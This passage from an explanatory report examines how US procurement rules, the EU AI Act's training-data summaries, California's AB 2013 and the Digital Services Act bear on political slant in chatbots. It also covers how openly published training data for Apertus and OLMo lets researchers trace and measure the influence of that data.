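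Critics objected that the government was claiming the power to define neutrality. The Brennan Center (2025) predicted that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist and former US science envoy for AI, said in *Trump’s ‘anti-woke AI’ order could reshape how US tech companies train* that whatever the administration disliked ended up in a "pejorative pile of woke". Roytburg (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating* that the order was part of the context in which Anthropic released its test. A company under such pressure has a reason to choose a definition of neutrality that the government will accept.

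The details followed in December, when Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, instructed agencies as director of the White House budget office. His version of the neutrality principle leaves out the reference to diversity. Agencies must request four things from every vendor:

- its policy on acceptable use
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training process, the known risks and the test scores
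- guides for users
- a way for users to report biased answers.

Depending on how it plans to use a model, an agency can ask for more, including system prompts, content filters, changes made to satisfy foreign regulators, and the results and methods of bias tests. Vought gives pairs of political prompts as an example of such a test.

Vendors can withhold a lot. Where practicable, agencies should avoid making them disclose "sensitive technical data" such as the model's parameters, and neither list includes the training data themselves. A reseller may know much less than the developer, which Vought tells agencies to take into account. National security systems are exempt. An article in Lawfare criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for largely sparing existing contracts, which agencies need only amend "to the extent practicable" and before any extension.

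This rule is partly about openness, because it exempts judgements that users can readily discover. xAI could argue that its line about "politically incorrect" claims complied, since anyone could read it on GitHub. The unpublished instructions it blamed for the Hitler posts would be harder to defend. The ban covers only intentional slant, so it doesn't apply to slant that nobody intended, such as what a model picks up from Chinese state media in its training data. An agency would have to object to the resulting answers as untruthful.

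Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued its own contract rules that May. Vendors make all these disclosures to the agency that buys the model, and Vought does not require anyone to publish them, so they do not directly help a voter who uses the same company's chatbot at home. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

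## The European Union's training-data summaries and election rules

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. General-purpose models can do many different tasks, and include those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Most leading companies' summaries are vague, and even a perfect one could not show why a chatbot recommended a particular party. The Act also has a clause on AI systems that influence voting, but it may not cover ordinary chatbots.

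### What companies have to disclose

Companies must use a form issued in July 2025, the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. In its first part, they identify the model and describe the data in general terms, including the languages and approximate size. For text, they select one of three ranges, which are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom. The think tank Open Future, which had proposed precise figures, objected to the ranges in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*.

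The second part covers the sources, with different levels of detail for each:

| Source | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one (over 3% of the public data of its type), and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and for what type of content (text, images and so on) |
| Other private datasets | Names only if already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
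| Websites it crawled | Names of its crawlers, dates, a description of the content, and a list of the top 10% of domains |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which services |
| AI-generated data | Which models produced it |
| Anything else, such as human ratings | A description in words |

In the third part, companies explain how they respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

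The form covers every stage of training, including post-training. It doesn't require information about pages that a chatbot fetches when answering, unless the model is also trained on them. The Commission acknowledges in a footnote that such pages may significantly influence the output, but leaves their disclosure voluntary.

Free and open-source models need a summary too. Companies must publish it by the time they release a model in the EU, and update it if training on further data makes it out of date. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until 2 August 2027 for older ones. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission can also inspect models and restrict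 their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office checks only whether a company has filled in the form properly, not whether a particular article is in the data.

### The list of crawled websites

The list of domains is probably the most useful part of the summary for anyone interested in political slant. It must contain the top 10% of the domains crawled, measured by how much content the company took from each. Small and medium-sized companies can list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

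If a large company had crawled 5 million domains, its list would name 500,000 of them, but the company would not have to state how much text came from each. A newspaper with a million articles would look the same on the list as a forum that barely qualified for it.

The list also leaves out sites in public collections such as Common Crawl, because the company didn't crawl those sites itself. The company only has to name the collection and link to it. Waight and colleagues found their copies of Chinese state media in a collection built from Common Crawl, so a complete list might include none of the sites that carried them. But if a company named the exact edition of Common Crawl, researchers could search the full text and learn much more than they could from a list of websites.

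The Commission's wording leaves some room for dispute. Its notice describes this disclosure as being in "summarised narrative form", but the form itself calls for a list of names such as "example.com". Soon after the Commission released the form, MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of the 10% rule.

### Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5

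Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is a few pages long. Anthropic ticks the highest range for the amount of text and reports collecting some data as late as July 2026. It names its crawler, ClaudeBot, and gives the crawling dates. It also confirms using licensed data, AI-generated text, chats from users who allowed this, and "acquired physical texts", presumably books.

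Anthropic doesn't name any websites in the space for domain names. It mentions technical documentation, open-source software, reference sites, document-sharing sites and maths sites, and says the data include "top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net", which is true of almost any collection of web pages. It names Common Crawl but doesn't say which edition.

The summary lists no newspapers and doesn't mention news, so it wouldn't help a voter who wondered which newspapers had shaped Claude's answers about rent. She would learn that Anthropic used "preference data" in post-training, but not who expressed the preferences or what they preferred. The form requires domain names but not these details about the preferences.

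Other companies did much the same. When enforcement began, researchers in Dublin found that no company had named the specific websites it crawled (AI Accountability Lab, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). They found nothing in Anthropic's summary about which domains it had scraped, although Reddit had sued the company in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI, for example, had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act instead of with its model documentation.

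### Grading the summaries

The lab grades each summary with a method from Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They broke the form down into 242 small questions, such as whether the company has given a contact address. An assessor marks each answer 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is not, and important questions carry more weight. For a group of questions, the score is essentially

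score = Σ (mark × weight) / Σ weight.

If three questions have weights of 3, 1 and 1 and receive marks of 0, 1 and 0.5, the score is 1.5/5, or 30%. A company that leaves an important field empty therefore gets a low score, even if it fills in the easy ones.

The transparency grade covers how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is. The usefulness grade covers whether people can find and understand it well enough to act on it, for example to enforce their copyright.

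In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found only four summaries, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, of which it had graded 64. It also listed 46 models that appeared to need a summary but had none the researchers could find, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of these may not need one, because a model derived from another doesn't always require a separate summary.

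| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | C | C |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |

Smaller developers received most of the highest grades, including the makers of Apertus, a Swiss model with public training data. So a developer can fill in the form well, although one that trained its model only on public or licensed data has less to explain.

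A low grade doesn't prove that a company broke the law, because Blankvoort and colleagues count optional fields as if they were mandatory. They do this to reward companies that disclose more than they must. One researcher scored each summary and another checked the result, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent scores would be.

The total also depends on how the sections are combined. The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the summary 49% for usefulness, a D+. The paper describes a plain average of the eight sections, but that would be about 59%, higher than the 56% that earned the same summary a C for transparency. The lab apparently gave more weight to sections with more questions or with questions that carry more weight. The difference between a C and a D+ therefore means little, but the missing domain names are a problem under any weighting.

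### Trade secrets and the AI Office's inquiry

Blankvoort and colleagues report that Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January that they were still working to understand the requirements. Trade secrets are a better argument for withholding details, because choosing and mixing training data well is part of what makes a model good, and the AI Act calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" but not "technically detailed". This justifies leaving out individual articles but hardly justifies leaving out domain names, since the Commission had already taken trade secrets into account when it decided to require them.

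In Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller argue that all the big companies train on essentially the same material, whatever public data they can get, so properly completed forms would list nearly identical domains and reveal no meaningful secrets. Warso and Keller suspected that the companies were buying time and waiting for someone else to publish first.

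Publishing even a list without secrets could have drawbacks. It could help publishers sue, and propagandists could use it to choose websites to plant text on. Helping publishers sue is close to the law's purpose of helping people enforce their rights. The propaganda risk is a more serious objection, though anyone can already guess that popular, freely accessible sites end up in training data.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission had contacted developers who had not published a summary or had not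 answered informal questions about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine.

This could produce more and perhaps better summaries. But a company might satisfy questions about copyright without telling voters anything more about political content. The AI Office also has other work that may seem more urgent. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement of the Act.

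### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a similar high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the datasets include copyrighted or personal material, and when the developers collected the data. The law has no standard form and doesn't require a list of domains, so companies can be even vaguer than in the EU.

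xAI challenged the law in federal court shortly before it took effect. It argued that California was taking its trade secrets and compelling it to speak, both in violation of the US Constitution. In March 2026, a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win.

In the EU, xAI has published a training-data summary for Grok 4.5, which received two Cs. A company can apparently publish such a summary without revealing much. This weakens the claim that disclosure endangers its secrets, but it also weakens the case for laws that require these summaries, unless regulators insist on the details.

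### What a voter would gain from a perfect summary

Suppose Google published a perfect summary for the Gemini model that recommended the AfD so often in Atkinson and Saproza's study. The summary would name the edition of Common Crawl that Google used and list the largest domains Google crawled itself. Researchers could download the Common Crawl data and count how many pages mention each party. If the AfD appeared twenty times as often as the BSW, that would support the idea that Gemini recommends parties more often when its training data mentions them more. Journalists could also check whether the list contained free state-run outlets but few independent newspapers.

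The counts would not show how much Google used each source, because it filters such collections and may use some sources more heavily than others, and the form doesn't require the exact mix. If the companies' lists are as similar as Open Future expects, any difference between two chatbots' advice would have to come from something else, such as the mix or the post-training. The form requires only a description of the human ratings and doesn't cover the system prompt or the fetched pages. A voter would therefore still not know why a chatbot recommended Party A to her.

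The Commission mainly had people other than voters in mind. Its notice lists copyright holders first, then people whose personal data companies have used, developers who build on the models, researchers and competitors. Voters would benefit mostly through the researchers.

A case before the EU's Court of Justice illustrates rights holders' lack of evidence about training data. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over Gemini's use of its articles. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, a non-binding opinion for the court, Szpunar (2026) finds nothing to support the assumption that Google trained Gemini on those articles, and treats the questions about training as hypothetical. A list of domains might have supplied the missing evidence. He accepts that the chatbot presumably used the articles to answer users, but companies can leave this kind of use out of their summaries.

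### When a system is "intended" to influence voting

The AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, which include AI systems "intended to be used for influencing" the outcome of an election or how people vote, but not tools whose output voters never see directly, such as campaign-planning software. The maker of a high-risk system must, among other things, examine the training data for bias, keep technical records, test accuracy and make human oversight possible. These duties could be more useful to a voter than a summary of the training data, because they concern how well the system works.

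But the Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies in instructions, advertising and technical documents. A campaign's chatbot that tries to win votes for one party clearly falls under the clause. OpenAI and Google offer their chatbots as general assistants, so they can argue that influencing votes is not the intended purpose, even if many people ask for political advice. The Act separately recognises "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which a company must consider once its system counts as high-risk. This makes it harder to argue that foreseeable use alone puts a system on the list.

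The Dutch data protection authority's demand that all AI voting advice meet the high-risk requirements makes sense as policy, since a skewed recommendation can do the same damage whether or not anyone intended it. But the current text of the law supports the demand less clearly.

The clause may fit a small voting aid better than ChatGPT. Someone who adapts a general system for a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. The maker of keus.nl, the Dutch voting aid that ran on Claude, might therefore have had to meet those duties even if Anthropic did not. The maker could reply that a voting aid is meant to inform people, not to influence them. The Act probably wouldn't cover the Wahl-O-Mat, because it doesn't treat a program that only applies rules written by people as AI.

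The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, as Dutton (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act deadline has moved, but data lineage can’t wait*. Amendments known as the AI Omnibus moved the date for systems on this list to 2 December 2027, after the French presidential election due in April that year.

Even then, a voter might not get an explanation of her result. In *AI Act*, its overview of the law, the European Commission gives one reason for regulation: people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision, such as one about hiring or public benefits. The law itself gives people a right to an explanation when someone uses a high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects them, but a recommendation that the voter is free to ignore probably isn't such a decision.

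### Duties for the most powerful models

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold the leading models exceed. Their providers must assess and reduce foreseeable risks, including harm to democratic processes, as Simon points out. These duties apply whatever the company intended, so they avoid the problem with the high-risk clause. They have been in force since August 2025, and the AI Office's first requests included extra questions for providers of such models.

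However, the duties leave a lot to the companies' judgement. Most leading providers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out how to meet the duties. It names four risks that signatories must always assess. The closest to this subject is harmful manipulation, which mainly concerns strategic attempts to distort what people believe or do. A chatbot that accidentally steers CDA supporters to the PVV doesn't fit that description well. A company could still identify skewed voting advice as a further risk, but it decides for itself whether the risk is serious enough. It also reports mostly to the AI Office, so the public may never see its reasoning.

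### Chatbots under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms, requires very large platforms and search engines to assess each year how their services might harm public debate and elections, reduce those risks and undergo independent audits. These duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them.

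The law covers some chatbots because people use them within a search engine or social network. The Commission designated Google Search and X in 2023, so Google has to consider the AI summaries on its results pages, and X has to consider Grok's replies to its users. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into X's use of Grok, mainly over sexualised images.

A standalone chatbot is harder to classify. Simon argues that chatbots don't fit neatly into the search engine category because they also write personalised answers, and that this leaves a gap between the two laws. ChatGPT is easily large enough to qualify, since OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for its search function in the six months to September 2025. The preamble to the AI Act also gives a chatbot that searches the web and combines the results as an example of AI used to provide a search engine. This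 supports applying the rules when ChatGPT searches for the parties' positions on rent, but gives less support for applying them when it answers the same question from training alone. A voter may not notice whether ChatGPT has searched the web.

The classification also affects outside checks, because approved researchers can request non-public data from designated services to study risks to elections. For a chatbot, this might include records of the pages it fetched or samples of anonymised political conversations, which the Dutch authority did not have when it tested chatbots with invented voters. It is much less certain that researchers could also get training data this way, and a company would probably cite trade secrets again.

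## Apertus and OLMo: models with public training data

The developers of Apertus and OLMo have published the models' training data, so researchers can read it without a company's permission. Swiss public research institutions developed Apertus, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, developed OLMo. Anyone can search the data for texts on the political topics these models are asked about and count how many lean left or right. It is still hard to prove that a particular text caused a particular answer, and few voters use either model.

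### What the two projects publish

Many models called open are only open-weight, which means their developers release the weights but may keep the training data secret. Ibrahim (2026), in *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, gives Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen as examples. A researcher can run Llama on her own computer and ask it any number of questions about rent caps, but she can't look up which articles on the subject were in its training data.

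| | Parameters | Pretraining data | Post-training data | Intermediate versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, OLMo | Public | Public | Public | Public |
| Llama, Qwen | Public | Largely secret | Largely secret | Largely secret |
| ChatGPT, Claude | Secret | Secret | Secret | Secret |

Xu, Turki and colleagues (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026) link to a list of every dataset used to train Apertus, with its exact version and licence. They have also released the example answers and preference pairs from post-training, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs private. For the first version, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (*Apertus*, 2025) published the programs that rebuild the filtered training data from its public sources.

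Intermediate versions are copies of the model that the developers saved during training. A researcher can ask each copy the same question about rent, find where the answer changed, and check which texts the developers had just added. This is practical for the larger Apertus model because its original pretraining had five stages, each with a different mix of data.

Apertus 1.5 came out in July 2026 with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and its developers plan version 2.0 for 2027. The AI Accountability Lab graded version 1.5's EU summary B+ for transparency, below the original's A. Ai2 released *Olmo 3* in November 2025 and an update, 3.1, three weeks later. The newest release, described in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, is a set of five small models for research on how language models learn. They are base models, not tuned for use as chatbots.

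### Who pays and who decides

ETH Zurich, EPFL in Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) lead Apertus. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, funding comes from the ETH Board, which oversees the federal institutes of technology, and from CSCS, which has contributed over 10 million hours of processor time. Researchers run the project, and the wider Swiss AI Initiative has a steering committee.

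Ai2 is a private organisation founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, and its own management decides what to build. Its funding is partly public. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia together promised it $152 million for open models.

The Apertus developers also wrote a charter of 11 principles for the model's behaviour, drawing on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus. They surveyed 163 Swiss residents, and on average 97.3% of those who took a side on a principle agreed with it. Such broad agreement is unsurprising for principles like using verified facts. Respondents ranked the principles on resolving value conflicts and on collective decision-making near the bottom, although these are probably the most relevant to party politics. Under the charter, the model should also support "human independence in decision-making", but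 the charter doesn't specify how a chatbot should weigh a rent cap against new construction.

### A judge with secret training data

To apply the charter to controversial topics in version 1.0, Hernández-Cano and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-32B, rate possible answers from 1 to 9. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. If it gave 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the score would be

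0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.1.

The judge then compared the five highest-scoring answers in pairs, and the training made Apertus more likely to produce answers like the winners.

Qwen's training data are not public. If Qwen rated criticism of the Chinese government slightly too low, Apertus might learn to avoid such criticism, and nobody would find the cause by searching the Apertus data. There is no evidence that this happened. The developers published Qwen's rating instructions, so an outside researcher could test for it by giving them to a different model and comparing the ratings. A researcher studying a commercial chatbot would have neither the instructions nor the rated answers.

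### Tracing an answer about rent

Suppose a voter asks OLMo about rent caps and it replies, "Supporters say a cap protects tenants from sudden increases, while critics warn that landlords may take flats off the market." Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that looks for the wording of such an answer in the training data. It works in four steps:

1. **Find matches.** The tool looks for the longest word sequences in the answer that also occur word for word in the data. Its index sorts every position in the collection alphabetically by the text that follows, so the tool can find a phrase the way a person finds a name in a phone book. Each comparison halves the remaining range, and 40 comparisons are enough for a trillion positions, since 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion.
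2. **Keep the unusual ones.** The tool multiplies the frequencies of the words in each sequence and keeps the sequences with the lowest results. Five words that each make up one in 1,000 words of text give 10⁻¹⁵. Five words that each make up one in 50 give about 3 × 10⁻⁹, so a match between them is much more likely to be a coincidence.
3. **Rank the documents.** It retrieves documents that contain the remaining sequences and ranks them with BM25, a standard search formula that rewards shared words, especially rare ones.
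4. **Show them.** It highlights the sequences in the answer, and the user can open the matching documents.

In this invented example, the tool might highlight "landlords may take flats off the market" and show a landlords' association's press release, a newspaper column and an economics blog. The voter would learn that the phrase is common among opponents of rent caps. A journalist could search the whole collection for the phrase and count how many sites of each kind use it, as Waight and colleagues did for Chinese state phrases in CulturaX.

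### Why a match is not proof of influence

The model might have produced the same sentence without the press release. Thousands of other documents may contain the same phrase, and the tool shows only a few of them. Its ranking measures how closely a document resembles the conversation, not how much the document affected the model.

A text can also influence an answer without matching its wording. If ten articles each warn in different words that landlords will sell up, together they could make the model more likely to repeat the warning in yet another wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar problem with computer code. When researchers renamed the variables, OLMoTrace could still find the source of very short passages, but beyond 15 tokens it did much worse than a competing method. Each new name broke up the matching text,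 leaving fragments that appeared in many documents.

For voting advice, the biggest difficulty may be that matches with the training data mostly explain a model's wording and rarely its choice. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to OLMo 2's moral judgements. Of all the words that matched the training data, 86% were in the model's preliminary reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in its decision. A decision is too short to contain many matching words, but so is a party recommendation. The words "Party A" occur in many documents, and finding them doesn't explain why the model chose that party.

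Tracing Apertus this way would probably be harder. To stop the model from reciting copyrighted text, its developers skipped about 2% of the tokens when correcting its predictions during training, so it rarely learns a long passage word for word. This protects writers, but it also removes many of the matches that a tracing tool needs, even though the passages can still influence the model's answers.

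### Estimating influence

If researchers could train a model both with and without a text, they could express its influence as

influence = ln(P with the text / P without it),

where P is the probability of the answer. If the probability of "Party A" is 0.55 with a newspaper's coverage of rent caps and 0.50 without it, the influence is ln(0.55/0.50), or about 0.095. A negative number would mean that the coverage made the answer less likely.

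Influence-estimation methods approximate this number without retraining the model. They calculate how training on a text would change the model's parameters and compare this with the change that would make the answer more likely. For example, in a model with only two parameters, making "Party A" more likely might require the first to rise by 1 and the second to fall by 2, written as (1, −2). An article that changes them by (2, −1) scores 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−2) = 4, so it makes the answer more likely, while one that changes them by (−1, 1) scores −3 and makes it less likely.

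Estimating each article's influence on an answer can detect an influential article that shares no phrase with the answer, but the estimates need checking. *TRAK* (2023) describes a test for one such method. Researchers train a model further on a set of short texts, note which facts it gets right only after that training, and see whether the method finds the texts that contain those facts. A party recommendation has no single text like this to find, because it may depend on small effects from thousands of articles. A researcher could get a plausible list of influential articles and have no easy way to tell whether it was right.

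The cost is also high. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the original pretraining of the larger Apertus model took roughly

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

Calculating the nudge from every text in the collection would take about as much again. Researchers can store compressed results and reuse them for later questions. Or they can examine only the texts about rent, but then they may miss the influence of other texts.

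Small open models make the direct experiment more affordable. The smallest Olmicro model has 275 million parameters, so training it on a given text takes about 1/250 of the computing that a 70-billion-parameter model needs. A university could train it with and without articles from one newspaper and compare the answers. However, the articles might affect a large chatbot differently.

### Left and right in OLMo's data

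Researchers can also check public training data as a whole for political slant. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) took random samples from the training data of a version of OLMo 2 and used a classifier to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training stage | Documents sampled | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning for each right-leaning |
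|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 299,915 | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Late pretraining | 200,000 | 5.2% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| Example answers | 193,447 | 1.5% | 0.12% | 11.8 |
| Preference data | 313,609 | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6.3 |

Most documents were neutral. Political texts were rarer in post-training than in pretraining, but more one-sided. A company or regulator that examined only the web pages would miss this.

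The post-training ratios are less certain than they look because they depend on only 242 example answers labelled right-leaning. If the classifier had mislabelled one neutral example in a thousand as right-leaning, that would account for about 190 of them. Such mistakes would affect the pretraining numbers less because those numbers are larger, but the labels themselves are debatable. A text in favour of public health insurance might count as left-leaning in the United States and as ordinary conservative policy in Germany.

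The researchers also compared the data with the model's answers on policy issues and found that the predominant stance in the data correlated strongly with the model's own. We would expect this if the texts shape the answers. The correlation doesn't establish how much each training stage contributes, since the data from all four stages leans the same way. Researchers could investigate that by asking the model the same questions before and after post-training, because Ai2 publishes both versions.

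It may also help explain why ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's answers were so much closer to Die Linke's positions than to the AfD's when Dormuth and colleagues gave them the Wahl-O-Mat statements. Those models were presumably trained on many similar web pages, but nobody outside the companies can repeat the count on their data.

A developer who knows the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning texts in the training data must still decide what it should be. Equal numbers would suit a country with two large parties better than the Netherlands, which has many parties, and matching the last election result would favour established parties. With public data, people can at least argue about the actual numbers.

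### How filters can change the political mix

Apertus also shows how well-meant rules about data can affect its political content. The developers excluded pages from websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including copies from earlier years. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages.

A filter that removes little of the text overall can still remove much of what comes from one kind of source. Suppose newspapers supply 5% of the text, publishers of 60% of that material opt out, and the filter removes 8% of all the text. Newspapers would then make up 2 of the remaining 92 parts, or about 2.2%, less than half their original share. Researchers could calculate the real figures from the published data. Party websites and state broadcasters have less reason to opt out, because they want to reach as many people as possible.

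The developers also removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. Their classifiers detect bias based on race, origem, gender and religion, among other things. This filtering could remove more text by radical opponents of immigration than by other political writers, and perhaps some text that quotes these opponents in order to criticise them. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for a less abusive model. The classifiers are also public, so a party that suspects unfair treatment can run its manifesto through them.

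### Few readers and few users

A person reading aloud at 150 words a minute without a break would need more than 100,000 years to get through 15 trillion tokens. Checking the data therefore falls to researchers and journalists with search tools, and someone has to pay them. A voter benefits only if one of them happens to study the topic she cares about.

According to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), journalists at Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, use Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts, follow politicians' positions and find contradictions between what they said and did. The journalists can check the model's findings against the transcripts, so this use depends less on its training data than a party recommendation would.

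Apertus has passed four million downloads, but that is a poor measure of use. Ibrahim reports that the team knows of at least 70 outside deployments. ChatGPT reaches far more people, so even a flawless audit of Apertus would give most people who ask a chatbot about politics no information about the one they use.

Performance is part of the reason. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses the model for translation, told Ibrahim that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it launched. Version 1.5 has improved, but the digital agency Liip still found it weaker than commercial models at keeping to its sources, which is a serious weakness for an election chatbot like wahl.chat. According to an interview with the developers by the software company ti&m, the first version's data ended in spring 2024, so the model would have needed retrieval to answer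 questions about the 2025 German election.

### Privacy and copyright

Openness causes some of the performance gap. A commercial developer can license a newspaper's archive and keep it private, but the Apertus team uses only data that others can also download. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which built a Southeast Asian model on Apertus, told Ibrahim that giving up some data affects performance.

Publishing the data also makes it easier to misuse. Before training, the Apertus team replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers, but this doesn't remove a private person's name or an old forum post about her politics. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, people can ask the developers to delete their data. The developers try to update their filters and plan to release new parameters at least twice a year, but they can't delete copies others have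 already downloaded.

Letting approved researchers search sensitive material without downloading it might be safer. Commercial companies could offer the same access, which would answer some of their objections about trade secrets. But the public would then have to trust whoever approves the researchers.

### Public models as common infrastructure

Supporters see Apertus as public infrastructure. Joshua Tan of Public AI compares it to "highways, water, or electricity" in the launch announcement from Swisscom (2025), a partner in the project. Xu and colleagues present such models as an alternative to depending on a few providers.

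For elections, the most practical advantage is control over updates. A library or newspaper could run its own copy of Apertus, keep the same version throughout a campaign and let auditors test the version voters use. A public model also makes it easier for others to build tools. Current AI took seven weeks to develop a chatbot on Apertus, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. People can also use the model for free through Public AI, according to its *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026).

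ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) concludes that Apertus has made Switzerland less dependent on foreign models but not fully independent. For example, Apertus's training code builds on Nvidia software.

State funding also makes a model's developers dependent on the government. Because governments have a stake in elections, a government that pays for a model might press its developers to change the charter, the filters or the training data. Publishing these offers some protection, because outsiders can compare each version with the last. It offers less protection against budget cuts, since a parliament that disliked the model's answers could refuse to pay for the next version, and nothing in the data would reveal why. The old versions would remain available, but their training data would contain less about each new election. Apertus already uses a large share of Switzerland's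 public computing resources, and its community lead acknowledges that people disagree about this.

Funding from several countries or foundations would make the model harder for any one government to control. Parties would also need a legal right to challenge its advice. Volt was able to take the German agency behind the Wahl-O-Mat to court because the constitution guarantees parties equal opportunities. If a public body with a similar duty offered voting advice based on Apertus, a small party that the model rarely recommended could sue and use the published training data as evidence.
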